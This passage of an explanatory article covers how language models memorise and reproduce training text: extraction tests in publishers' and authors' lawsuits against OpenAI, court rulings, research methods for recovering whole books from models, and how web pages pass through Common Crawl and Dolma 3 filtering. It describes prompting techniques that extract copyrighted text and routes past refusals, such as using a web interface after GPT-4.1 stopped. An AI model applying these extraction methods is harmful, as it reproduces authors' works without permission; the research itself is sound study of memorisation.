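Both sides therefore ran tests aimed at particular works. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and other news items, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. With prompts designed to provoke copying, he obtained an average of 2.3 per cent of the text of 19 works. Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable to ordinary users. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than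 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each affected work. Most news articles evidently can't be extracted even with this much effort. But the publishers are suing over about 10.8 million articles, so if the true share is near 2.6 per cent, parts of hundreds of thousands of articles could be extracted.

The authors' expert got the longest passage, 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, after more than 5.3 million prompts. Nearly all of these prompts supplied text from the authors' books and asked for the continuation. GPT-4.1, a later model than any in the lawsuit, had produced no qualifying block from the same novel when Ahmed and colleagues gave it only the opening. The two tests used different models, but the contrast suggests that a score of zero may depend on the prompt.

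### The dispute over the conversation logs

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the *Times* sued. They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version OpenAI handed over had 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". A later version had fewer, but the publishers say it still hid their names and web addresses in many places, making it harder to search.

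They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. Deletions and redactions could have hidden some cases, but nobody can now count what was removed. They also complained that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. That complaint has little bearing on recall from parameters, because in those conversations the model could copy the article from its prompt.

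Conversations logged after OpenAI introduced its output filter cannot show what the model would have written without it. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Those earlier conversations may already be part of the paper's count, since 20 million and 88 million make 108 million. If so, copied book text was rare before the filter as well. Even if all 31 cases came from the earlier group, the rate would be about one in 2.8 million conversations. The number could still be low because of refusal training or because few users ask for pages of a novel.

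The authors still say that OpenAI's models reproduce their work for users. Most of their evidence is blacked out in the public version of their memorandum, so outsiders cannot yet weigh it against OpenAI's figures.

### What courts have decided so far

The American case is still open. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on the plaintiffs' works was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* on 11 November 2026 that the judge would take up the question soon.

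In 2025, two American judges ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training a language model can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of plaintiffs had presented compelling evidence of copied text in the models' outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that such evidence could change the result, because courts in earlier cases about scanned books gave weight to how well the copies were protected. Effective safeguards can therefore matter in law even if they hide stored text without removing it.

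European courts have looked more directly at whether a model contains a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights organisation sued over song lyrics, and a Munich court found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and their memorised form inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI announced an appeal in December 2025, which was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study the following month. In November 2025, however, England's High Court found in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not itself store its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the English court might have decided otherwise if it had seen proof that the model's parameters held copies.

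## How a model reaches the ending of a text

A model can produce the last page of a novel in three ways. It can write the whole book from its opening, continue from the lines just before the ending, or answer a request that gives only the title, such as "Write out the last paragraph of *The Great Gatsby*."

If the model writes out the whole text from the opening, the user has to supply only a few words, but the model has to follow the text accurately for tens of thousands of words. If it continues from the lines just before the ending, it has to recall only a short passage, but the user must already have most of the last page. If the user asks for the ending by title, they don't need the book or have to wait through a long output, but the model has to start near the end of the text without the words that normally lead up to that point.

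### Writing the whole book from its first words

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out the first Harry Potter novel from the six-token prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model completed the name and the sentence, then produced all 17 chapters, or about 106,000 tokens.

A short program had the model write 50 tokens at a time, added them to the text so far, and used the result as the next prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 tokens for every 50 new ones, so after the first few pages the model was continuing its own copy of the book. The program chose each batch by beam search, with eight candidates at a time, which involves no random choices. Two sets of hardware produced identical copies.

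In a word-by-word comparison with the Books3 edition, the copy scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mommy" for "Mummy", though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. In the first chapter, the model had Hagrid say that he would be taking Sirius his bike back, which looked like an invention but appears in editions printed before 2004. Later editions have a different line because the old one conflicted with the plot of later books.

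At chapter breaks, the model tended to predict the marker that ends a text, so the program replaced it with the next heading, such as "CHAPTER TWO", and the model continued. Perhaps the training data included copies of the novel with each chapter on a separate web page, but nobody outside Meta can check.

The program also controlled when the output stopped, using a limit of 113,000 tokens that the researchers chose because they knew the book's length. Ahmed and colleagues noticed a clearer signal of the ending from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often added "THE END" after reproducing a whole book.

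Where a book ends can depend on the copy. The Books3 file of the first Harry Potter novel continues with the opening chapter of the second, and Cooper and colleagues cut that chapter before comparing the texts. In the Books3 file of *1984*, an appendix and selections from Orwell's other writing follow the novel.

### Why the model has to recover from mistakes

Suppose a model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time. It will make its first mistake after about 1,000 tokens on average, or two to three pages. Its chance of writing all 106,000 tokens of the Harry Potter novel without a mistake is

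0.999^106,000 ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

For an even chance of a perfect copy, it would need to be right about 99.9993 per cent of the time.

But a mistake stops the model from reaching the ending only if the model can't return to the correct text. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would make about 106 mistakes in the whole novel. If it recovered from each one 99 per cent of the time, it would reach the end in about 34 per cent of attempts (0.99^106). If it recovered only 90 per cent of the time, it would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. These figures are only a rough guide because real mistakes aren't independent of each other, but they show that the chance of reaching the ending depends heavily on how often the model recovers.

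Llama must have recovered from errors many times. A score of 0.992 means that roughly 0.8 per cent of the words didn't match, or about 600 words in a novel of nearly 80,000. Small differences probably did little harm because almost everything else in the prompt was still correct. After "Mommy", the book's next words are still by far the most likely continuation.

A mistake that points the model to another part of the book is more serious. In some early runs, the model moved on to a new chapter without predicting the end of the old one, so the program miscounted the chapters and later inserted the wrong number. This could make the model repeat parts of chapters it had already written.

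The researchers needed nine tries to get the procedure working, including three for setup and debugging. The third try recovered chapters 1 to 9 and chapter 12. The model drifted from the text if it wrote too much at each step. They describe the result as proof that a whole book can be recovered, but they deliberately chose one that the model had memorised unusually well.

The same program did not reach the end of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", which is reprinted in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Starting from the first sentence, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 10,000 words almost exactly, or 68 per cent of the essay. The copy stopped being accurate at a section break. The program was designed to insert a chapter heading whenever the model predicted the end of a text, so an unsuitable heading may have caused the model to stop following the essay. If so, the model may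 have stored the last third of the essay too.

Commercial models can also refuse to continue, as GPT-4.1 did after the first chapter of Harry Potter. Ahmed and colleagues got further through ChatGPT's web interface, where they obtained the first four of the nine chapters of *The Great Gatsby*.

In early tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 strayed from the books' text within 300 requests to continue. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out books from beginning to end.

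### Continuing from the lines just before the ending

The standard 50-token test covers endings, since the last passages tested in a novel include its final words. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of *1984*, so it can very probably write the novel's last sentence when given the 50 tokens before it.

A model doesn't seem to memorise the end of a text later than the beginning. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families on strings of random letters. A letter's position in the string usually had almost no relation to when the model learned it (the correlations were mostly between −0.1 and 0.1). With more repetition, the models needed fewer of the preceding letters to recall the next one. These strings had at most 1,024 tokens, so the results may not hold for a whole novel.

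Position can matter a great deal when a model has to retrieve the text, though. Developers often cut training text into segments that fit the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on segments of 8,192 tokens. About 2 per cent of the training data came from public-domain books, and the rest was educational web text. The researchers divided book segments into groups of 500 and repeated each group's segments a fixed number of times, ranging from 1 to 128 across groups.

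They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of each segment. The table shows the longest continuation that each model reproduced without a single mistake, and for how many segments it did so:

| Copies in the training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | None of 50 tokens or more | 50 tokens (2 segments) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1 segment) | 5,000 tokens (2 segments) |
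| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1 segment) | 8,000 tokens (46 segments) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1 segment) | 8,000 tokens (131 segments) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1 segment) | 8,000 tokens (248 segments) |

At 128 copies, the largest model recited about 20 pages perfectly for almost half of the segments. That requires roughly 99.99 per cent accuracy per token. At 99.9 per cent, it would have succeeded on only about one segment in 3,000.

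Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even 64 or 128 tokens into the segment. Longer prompts helped, but recall never reached the level it had with prompts from the segment's opening. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better from these later positions than the 3-billion-parameter one. Hiding the marker at the start of each segment from the smallest model barely changed its recall from the opening, so it must have relied mainly on the opening words.

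A segment can start partway through a book. The first Harry Potter novel would fill about 13 segments of this length. If a model could recall text only from the start of a segment, it would have to begin at the start of the final segment to reach the novel's last page easily, and that could be many pages earlier.

Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, can continue either Harry Potter or *1984* from almost any point. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues divided their books in the same places every time. Copies of a famous novel from different sources have different introductions and page breaks, so the divisions would fall in different places and give the model many more starting points. Another reason may be that Llama is almost nine times the size of their largest model. A less widely copied book may have only a few good starting points, and its last page may not be near any of them.

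### How much of the lead-up the model needs

A longer quotation from just before the ending should make recall more reliable, especially if the prompt also contains other text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* with 50,000 random web passages from the Pile and three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the start of a passage and calculated the probability of the next 32 tokens. They then repeated the test with a related or an unrelated document placed before the passage.

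A passage counted as extractable if its continuation had a probability of at least about one in nine million, far below the 0.1 per cent threshold used in the study of books. Even so, only 0.2 per cent of the continuations were extractable from Llama 3 8B with 32-token prompts, and 1.3 per cent with 128-token prompts.

With short prompts, the extra document often changed which passages a model could recall. Of the passages a model could recall in at least one condition (with or without the document), it could recall 64 to 73 per cent in both. With 128-token prompts, this share rose to 91 to 95 per cent. The document mainly affected passages already close to the threshold.

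The opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" was one of these borderline cases. Given the first two lines and most of the third, Llama 3 8B had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of continuing correctly. When the researchers added text that included a forum question about a word for someone who loves silence, the chance rose to about one in 6,700. The related topic may have helped, since the poem's first two lines call the urn a bride of quietness and a foster-child of silence.

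If endings behave like these web passages, quoting the second-to-last paragraph should work more reliably than quoting a single sentence. The prompt's format also matters. When Satvaty and colleagues presented the opening of each passage as a user's message, recall fell sharply in all three models. This format put a marker for the start of the assistant's reply between the opening and its continuation, which had been adjacent in the training text.

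### Asking for the ending by title

When a user gives only a title, the model has none of the text that leads up to the ending. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, studied a small version of this problem with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They distinguished between sequential access, reciting a text from the beginning, and random access, starting from a chosen point.

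Researchers trained a language model on 440 short Wikipedia passages, each with a label such as its title or a number. They also trained it to recite 400 of the passages when given their labels, then asked it to recite the other 40. It recited 85 per cent of these exactly when the labels were titles and 95 per cent when they were numbers.

Next, they asked for individual sentences, with requests like "What is sentence [1] of Document #2033?" The model gave the correct sentence only 34.5 per cent of the time, and its correct answers were mostly first sentences. The 40 passages contained 200 sentences in total. If it got all 40 first sentences right, it got only 29 of the other 160 right. When the passage was in the prompt, it answered correctly 97 per cent of the time, so it clearly understood the task.

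When the model recited the whole passage before giving the requested sentence, its success rate rose sharply to 98.5 per cent, because it could copy the sentence from text it had just written. Reciting first also raised its score on questions about the passages from 26.7 to 59.7 per cent when the passages were labelled with titles.

Zhu and colleagues found similar difficulties in Qwen 1.5 4B and Llama 2 7B but did not test larger models. Today's largest models may be much better at starting in the middle of a text. Still, the experiment suggests that a model is more likely to get a poem's last stanza right if it writes out the poem from the beginning. A novel is usually too long for this, since the model would have to write out the entire book without losing its place.

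### Which clues help a model find a line of verse

In their test of famous poems, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh also compared different clues. Besides the previous line, some prompts included two memorable words from the missing line, or all of its words in scrambled order. These are the percentages of lines completed correctly:

| Model and poet | Previous line only | Plus two words | Plus all words, scrambled |
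| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, Shakespeare | 92.6% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Shakespeare | 80.3% | 60.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.2, Hafez | 44.5% | 33.8% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Hafez | 7.1% | 3.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Saadi | 2.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |

GPT-5.2 could recall almost none of Saadi's lines, so changing the prompt could hardly harm its recall, and the extra words let it work out some of the answers. The extra words may have interfered with its recall of Hafez because, in the training text, each line leads straight into the next, without a list of words in between.

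The results for Shakespeare complicate this explanation, because extra words helped GPT-5.2 but two words made DeepSeek V3.2 perform much worse. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had memorised the sonnets so thoroughly that an unusual prompt no longer mattered, as with the strongly memorised web passages in the test by Satvaty and colleagues.

When models failed on the Persian poems, they often invented a line, paraphrased the correct one in prose or supplied a line from a different poem. A model asked for a poem's ending could make the same mistakes, and a reader who doesn't know the poem might not notice.

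### Recalling the line before a given one

Someone who remembers a book's last sentence may ask a model for the paragraph before it. The model must then recall earlier text from later text, but it was trained only to predict each token from the text that precedes it.

Models have a similar problem with facts. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by Berglund and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Lines of text probably behave much like this, but Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh only asked models for the next line, so their tests provide no direct evidence.

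A model that has memorised the whole poem could get around the problem by reciting it from the beginning until it reaches the line the user gave. The answer would be the line before it. For the last page of a novel, the user would need to supply text from slightly earlier in the book, which someone who remembers only the last sentence can't do.

### Why a famous last line is easier than the last page

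A typical list of great last lines gives a novel's title and then its closing sentence. A model trained on such pages can recall the closing sentence from the title, without starting from the words before it in the book.

Zhu and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by training GPT-2 on extra versions of each passage, each with a different sentence moved to the front. The model then gave the requested sentence correctly every time. When they added the same number of ordinary copies instead, its success rate fell from 34.5 to 23.5 per cent. Copies in which a sentence directly follows the title therefore seem especially useful for answering a request by title. The passages were short Wikipedia texts, so the result may not extend to novels.

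The last line is also much shorter than the last page. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, it would write a 20-token sentence perfectly about 82 per cent of the time, but a 400-token page only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Knowing how a story ends without knowing the words

A model that has learned only the gist of an ending, from reviews or study guides, can still write a version that is hard to recognise as invented. When GPT-4.1 failed to recite *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar Royce fights the Others, the icy creatures of the novel's opening scene, and falls bleeding in the snow while Will, another member of the Night's Watch, looks on helplessly. This broadly follows George R. R. Martin's plot, but GPT-4.1 has Ser Waymar shout "For the Watch", where Martin has him shout "For Robert!"

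That scene comes from the beginning of the book, but a model could invent a last page in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues noticed, with every book and all four models, that text which did not match the book often kept its plot, themes and character names. They did not measure how often this happened. A reader who has only seen a film version could easily mistake such a page for the real one, because it would have the right characters and events.

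Llama 3.1 70B did something similar with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which it had barely memorised. Cooper and colleagues gave it the first paragraph and let it continue until the text was 2,000 tokens long. The model named the hero, James Stark, and another character, Mason Faim, neither of whom appears by name in that paragraph. The researchers found no text copied from the rest of the novel. Eventually the model repeated the opening paragraph and started the story over.

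## How a public web page can fail to enter the training data

Llama 3.1 70B recalled almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained it on the whole novel. Most web pages never enter the training data, because developers discard much more text than they use.

Suppose that in March 2024 a retired teacher publishes a 750-word post (about 1,000 tokens) on her personal blog about repairing her grandfather's radio. Commercial developers disclose little about how they choose training text, so outsiders can't trace her post into ChatGPT or Claude. But they can follow its likely route through an open project. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the research institute Ai2, describes in detail how the institute built Dolma 3, the collection of text used to train a family of language models. Dolma 3 shows where a page can be dropped, but commercial developers such as OpenAI and Google may use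 other crawlers and filters, so it can't show what happened to her post there.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

About three quarters of the text in Olmo 3's main training stage came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived samples of the public web since 2008. Its crawler, CCBot, finds pages through links on other pages and through sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. If nobody links to the teacher's blog and CCBot has not found a sitemap for it, the post never enters the archive.

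CCBot doesn't fetch every page it knows about. Thrush (2022) asked how it selects pages in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, and the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described a scoring system. Each page starts with a score based on its ranking. The program adds a little for every day since CCBot last fetched the page, and more if it never has. It subtracts a little for every day since CCBot last saw the page's address, and a further amount if the page was missing or unchanged at the last visit. It then drops pages with low scores and pages over the limit for their site.

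In a reply to Hugo's *Mixture of questions* (2023), Nagel explained that the number of pages sampled from a site depends on its harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web, so well-connected sites are favoured. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, or about 62 per domain. Only 479 million of the addresses were new, about 14 per domain. A blog with few incoming links will probably have fewer pages crawled than average.

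Common Crawl misses many sites entirely. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found that its lists for July to September 2026 covered 13.4 per cent of registered German domains and 23.7 per cent of Slovak ones. Some registered domains have no working website, but that explains only part of the low coverage. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 responded and 2,254 were on the list, so the crawls covered at most 29 per cent of the working sites.

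A page's absence from the newest crawl is weak evidence that it is missing from the whole archive. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. The crawler might fetch the radio post once in 2024 and then not return for a long time. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, from 2013 to the end of 2024, so one visit in that period could be enough to include the post.

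Common Crawl also cuts very large files short. The limit was 1 MiB, or roughly a million characters, until March 2025, when it rose to 5 MiB. This doesn't affect blog posts, but the old limit would have cut off the ending of a novel as long as *Ulysses* on a single page.

Developers also run their own crawlers, which may reach a page that CCBot missed, but these skip many sites too. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery, reported that OpenAI's GPTBot visited 28.97 per cent of the sites it protects, down from 35.46 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic's ClaudeBot visited 18.80 per cent.

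### Blocks, logins and pages built by scripts

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a robots.txt file, but a crawler can ignore the request. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how to block its crawler, CCBot, this way. Ai2 says it followed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls when it collected academic PDFs for Olmo 3. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect machine-readable opt-outs.

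Estimates of how many sites opt out vary widely with the sample. Lawenda checked ordinary sites in five countries. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals* is from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

| Source and date | Sites | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | 3.4 million working sites on Common Crawl's lists | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic |
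| Lawenda, October 2026 | 7,787 working sites from a random Slovak sample | Any opt-out from AI training | 4.30% |
| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 sites | Rules against CCBot by name | 7.3% |
| IPTC, 2026 | Sites in IPTC's own sample | Rules against CCBot | 41.3% |

IPTC's figure is probably so high because news publishers block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. Lawenda cites an earlier study that found 48 per cent of top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Zyte found that a further 27.2 per cent of its sites turned away all automated visitors, which Lawenda did not count as an AI opt-out. Lawenda's figures are the better guide for a personal blog, and judging by them, a deliberate block is an unlikely reason for its absence from the training data.

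An opt-out may not keep a page out of Common Crawl. Among the listed sites that named AI crawlers in robots.txt, only 18 per cent in Hungary and 53 per cent in Poland also blocked CCBot. The true shares are higher, because sites that block CCBot tend to be missing from the lists. Most Czech and Slovak sites that opted out instead used a line to ask developers not to train on their text. CCBot can still archive these pages, so the opt-out works only if the developer notices the line and obeys it.

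The teacher may not have made the choice herself. Software companies and hosting providers often write robots.txt for their customers, and Lawenda found that these companies' default settings produced 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list. An opt-out that was on by default was active on 60 to 95 per cent of a provider's sites, while one that owners had to switch on was active on at most 2.1 per cent.

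Other blocks don't appear in robots.txt. According to Search Engine Journal, domains created on Cloudflare after July 2025 block AI crawlers by default. Lawenda instead describes the change as a question that Cloudflare asks new customers. Cloudflare can stop a crawler before it reaches the site, even if robots.txt allows it. Common Crawl also stays away from publishers that demand this in legal letters, as its engineer Greg Lindahl told Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*.

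Blocking a crawler only stops its later visits. If CCBot had archived the radio post in April 2024 and the teacher had blocked CCBot in May, the April crawl could still supply the text to Dolma 3.

CCBot can't read a post that only logged-in members can see. It also doesn't run JavaScript, the code that many modern sites use to load their text after the page opens. On such a site, CCBot archives what Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit* describes as an empty shell. The teacher would have no reason to suspect this, since her full post would appear in a browser and her page might still appear in Google.

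### From web page to clean text

When Common Crawl visits a page successfully, it gets the page's code, which mixes the post with menus, cookie notices and links to other posts. Developers use a program to extract the main text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that only 58 per cent of 194.9 billion captures yielded at least 500 characters (about 85 words) of cleaned text.

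Cleaning can also remove lines from a post that stays in the dataset. Dolma 3's software deleted lines that had too many digits or contained phrases such as "read more". If the teacher listed the values of the parts she replaced, the program could delete that list and keep the paragraphs around it. Somebody who later tested a model against the live page would count the missing lines as failures of recall, although the model had never trained on them.

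The next filters remove whole documents. Dolma 3 mostly follows the recipe of *DataComp-LM* (2024), an open project for comparing training collections. A list of banned words in web addresses removed 0.9 per cent of the starting collection. Limits on length removed 40 per cent, rules about symbols and letters 22 per cent, and a check for repetition within a document 12.5 per cent. These rules remove a lot of rubbish, but they also remove very short posts, which could easily include a three-sentence diary entry.

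The next filter usually removes posts that are not in English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40 per cent of documents passed the English filter for FineWeb, a widely used open collection from the company Hugging Face. FineWeb2 used the other 60 per cent to build a collection in other languages. The English filter in Dolma 3 removed only 2.4 per cent of the starting documents, probably because earlier rules had discarded most of the text in other languages.

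### Removing copies

The 38.7 billion documents left in Dolma 3 contained many repeats, partly because Common Crawl had captured the same pages several times. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion. The next program compared the short runs of tokens in pairs of documents and was designed to catch near-copies that shared at least 80 per cent of them.

Suppose the teacher later changes 20 scattered tokens in her post. Each change alters three runs of three tokens, so the two versions share 938 of 1,058 distinct runs, or 89 per cent. If the program compares them, it will probably treat them as copies and keep the one with the latest crawl date. A reader who tests a model with the original version could then find differences that come from the teacher's edits.

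The program might never compare two versions of a post, though. Ai2 divided the collection into 32 parts and searched for near-copies only within each part. If documents were assigned to parts at random, two versions would have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. A famous text with hundreds of near-copies could keep up to 32 of them, one from each part. This may be one reason popular works stay repeated after deduplication.

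A last step removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 words, but kept at least one copy of each. If the teacher quoted a long paragraph from a radio manual that other pages also quote, the program could cut that paragraph from her post.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-copies within each of 96 crawls, but not between them. If ten crawls captured the radio post, FineWeb could contain ten copies of it, while Dolma 3 would start its final selection with one. For a page that nobody else has copied, the method of removing duplicates could affect the number of copies in the training data more than anything the page's author does.

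### Who decides what counts as quality

Ai2 next sorted Dolma 3's remaining web documents into 24 topics and used a small classifier to rank the documents within each topic by quality. It had trained the classifier to favor text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from an internet forum, and to mark down text that resembles ordinary web pages. The classifier might therefore score a clear explanation of how to replace a capacitor higher than a post by the teacher that consists mostly of memories of the grandfather, even if the post is well written.

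Ai2 discarded the lowest 40 per cent of each topic. Above that line, the number of copies in the training data rose with quality, up to a limit of seven, according to the formula

copies = C(x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

where x is the document's position in the ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and C, p and λ are numbers that Ai2 adjusted for each topic.

With the illustrative values p = 2, λ = 0 and C = 7.7, the total amount of web text is about the same as in the real mixture. A post in the middle of the ranking then gets 0.08 copies, or roughly an 8 per cent chance of inclusion. The chance is 31 per cent for a post 60 per cent of the way up the ranking and 69 per cent for one 70 per cent of the way up. The best post gets nearly three copies. Under these rules, a decent but unremarkable post can pass every filter and still be left out by chance.

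Some developers use much stricter filters, which would probably exclude a holiday diary. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, contains 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or less than 9 per cent.

The subject matters as well. Ai2 trained many small models on different mixtures and looked for the proportions that gave the best scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The resulting mixture strongly favoured web pages about science and software. It also gave more weight to some sources than others:

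| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mixture | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

If the teacher had published a page of worked algebra problems instead, the page would have been far more likely to enter Olmo 3's training data and to appear there several times.

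### How many pages survive

These are the numbers for Dolma 3's general web pages, from the text of the 104 crawls to the main training stage:

| Stage | Documents | Out of every 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from the crawls | 252.6 billion | 10,000 |
| After rules on language and quality | 38.8 billion | 1,536 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 507 |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 388 |
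| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 384 |
| In the final mixture | 3.15 billion | 125 |

Only 1.2 per cent of the documents entered the final mixture. A given page had a better chance than that, because ten captures of one page count as ten documents at the start and at most one at the end. If the early filters treated repeated and unrepeated text alike, about 15 per cent of distinct texts passed them. About a third of those entered the final mixture, so a distinct text had roughly a 5 per cent chance overall.

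The radio post should have a better chance of inclusion than that average, since it is in English and has several paragraphs of ordinary prose. If it passes the early filters, its chance is about one in three, depending on its topic and quality score. All these figures cover only pages that Common Crawl had already captured, so the chance for public pages in general is lower.

Even a post in the mixture may not reach the model. The main training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, stopped after 5.5 trillion of the mixture's 5.93 trillion tokens, leaving about 7 per cent unused. If the post was in the part that was used, its 1,000 tokens made up about one part in 8,400 of a single batch, the group of texts used for one adjustment of the parameters. The main stage had roughly 656,000 batches.

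### When a model trains on a rewritten page

A developer can also train a model on a page's information without its sentences by having another language model rewrite the page. Suppose the teacher wrote, "Grandad's old set hummed like a beehive until I swapped the fat grey capacitor behind the dial." The rewriting model might turn this into a quiz question about which part to replace when an old radio hums. A model trained on the question could learn which part to replace, but not the teacher's comparison to a beehive, which the question leaves out.

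*Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes Nvidia's version of Common Crawl, which includes text rewritten as questions and answers, condensed passages or lists of facts. When Ai2 tested the rewritten text for Olmo 3, the questions and answers helped with some kinds of test. Ai2 left out the condensed passages and lists because they did worse than natural text.

Ai2 also made its own rewritten data. It had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments from academic sections of Reddit into multiple-choice questions, and used 5.9 billion tokens of the result. Another model rewrote a collection of mathematical web pages, shrinking it from 9.6 to 5.6 billion tokens.

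All of this went into a second training stage of 100 billion tokens, about 58 per cent of which were synthetic (rewritten or otherwise artificially generated). The main stage had used natural text, so a page could appear there in its original wording and later in rewritten form. Models tend to retain wording from late in training best, and paraphrases do little for exact recall, so rewriting probably widens the gap between how much of a page's information a model can recall and how much of its text it can quote.

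### Training that skips some of the words

Developers can also train on the original text in a way that makes it harder for the model to memorize. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to predict every token in a passage. The Goldfish loss excludes some tokens, which the model still reads as context for later ones but isn't trained to predict. A rule based on the preceding tokens determines which ones to skip, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. Otherwise the model could learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

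If the rule skips half the tokens, a 50-token passage has about 25 missing. Even if the model could guess each one correctly half the time, it would get them all right only once in about 34 million attempts. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested this setting on models with 70 and 405 billion parameters during further training on Wikipedia articles. Exact recall fell to about the level for articles outside that training. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorised some of the skipped tokens before the experiment.

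Skipping far fewer tokens can also reduce recall. Xu and colleagues skipped 2 per cent and measured recall of public-domain books with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the true text appears in the output in the right order. After training on 128 copies, their ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

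This effect is larger than the skipped tokens alone would produce. A 500-token passage has about ten of them, so a model that got only those wrong would still score about 0.98. The models seem to have diverged from the passage and got other tokens wrong too.

*Apertus* (2025) suggests this is because the gaps prevent the model from building a long chain from a passage's opening words to the rest. The two open Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained with the Goldfish loss from the start. Their developers inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times, then prompted the models for the next 500 tokens. Both models scored about 0.18, no better than for unrelated books, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

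Despite these results, a model might still be able to quote short passages. If 2 per cent of tokens are skipped at random, about 36 per cent of 50-token passages will have no gap. A model could learn one of those exactly, and a Rouge-L score over 500 tokens might not detect it.

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), a model trained with the Goldfish loss learned more slowly than an ordinary model given the same amount of text. It caught up when both had been trained to predict the same number of tokens, and it did about as well on most tests.

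Some alternatives work less well. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried three other training methods on their tiny models with planted sequences. One, which ignores the hardest examples, reduced recall of one type of sequence only from 13.1 to 12.9 per cent. Another eliminated recall, but the model failed to learn ordinary language.

The Goldfish loss would matter for the radio post mainly if other sites had copied the post many times, because ordinary models rarely store a single copy word for word.

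### Posts that come too late

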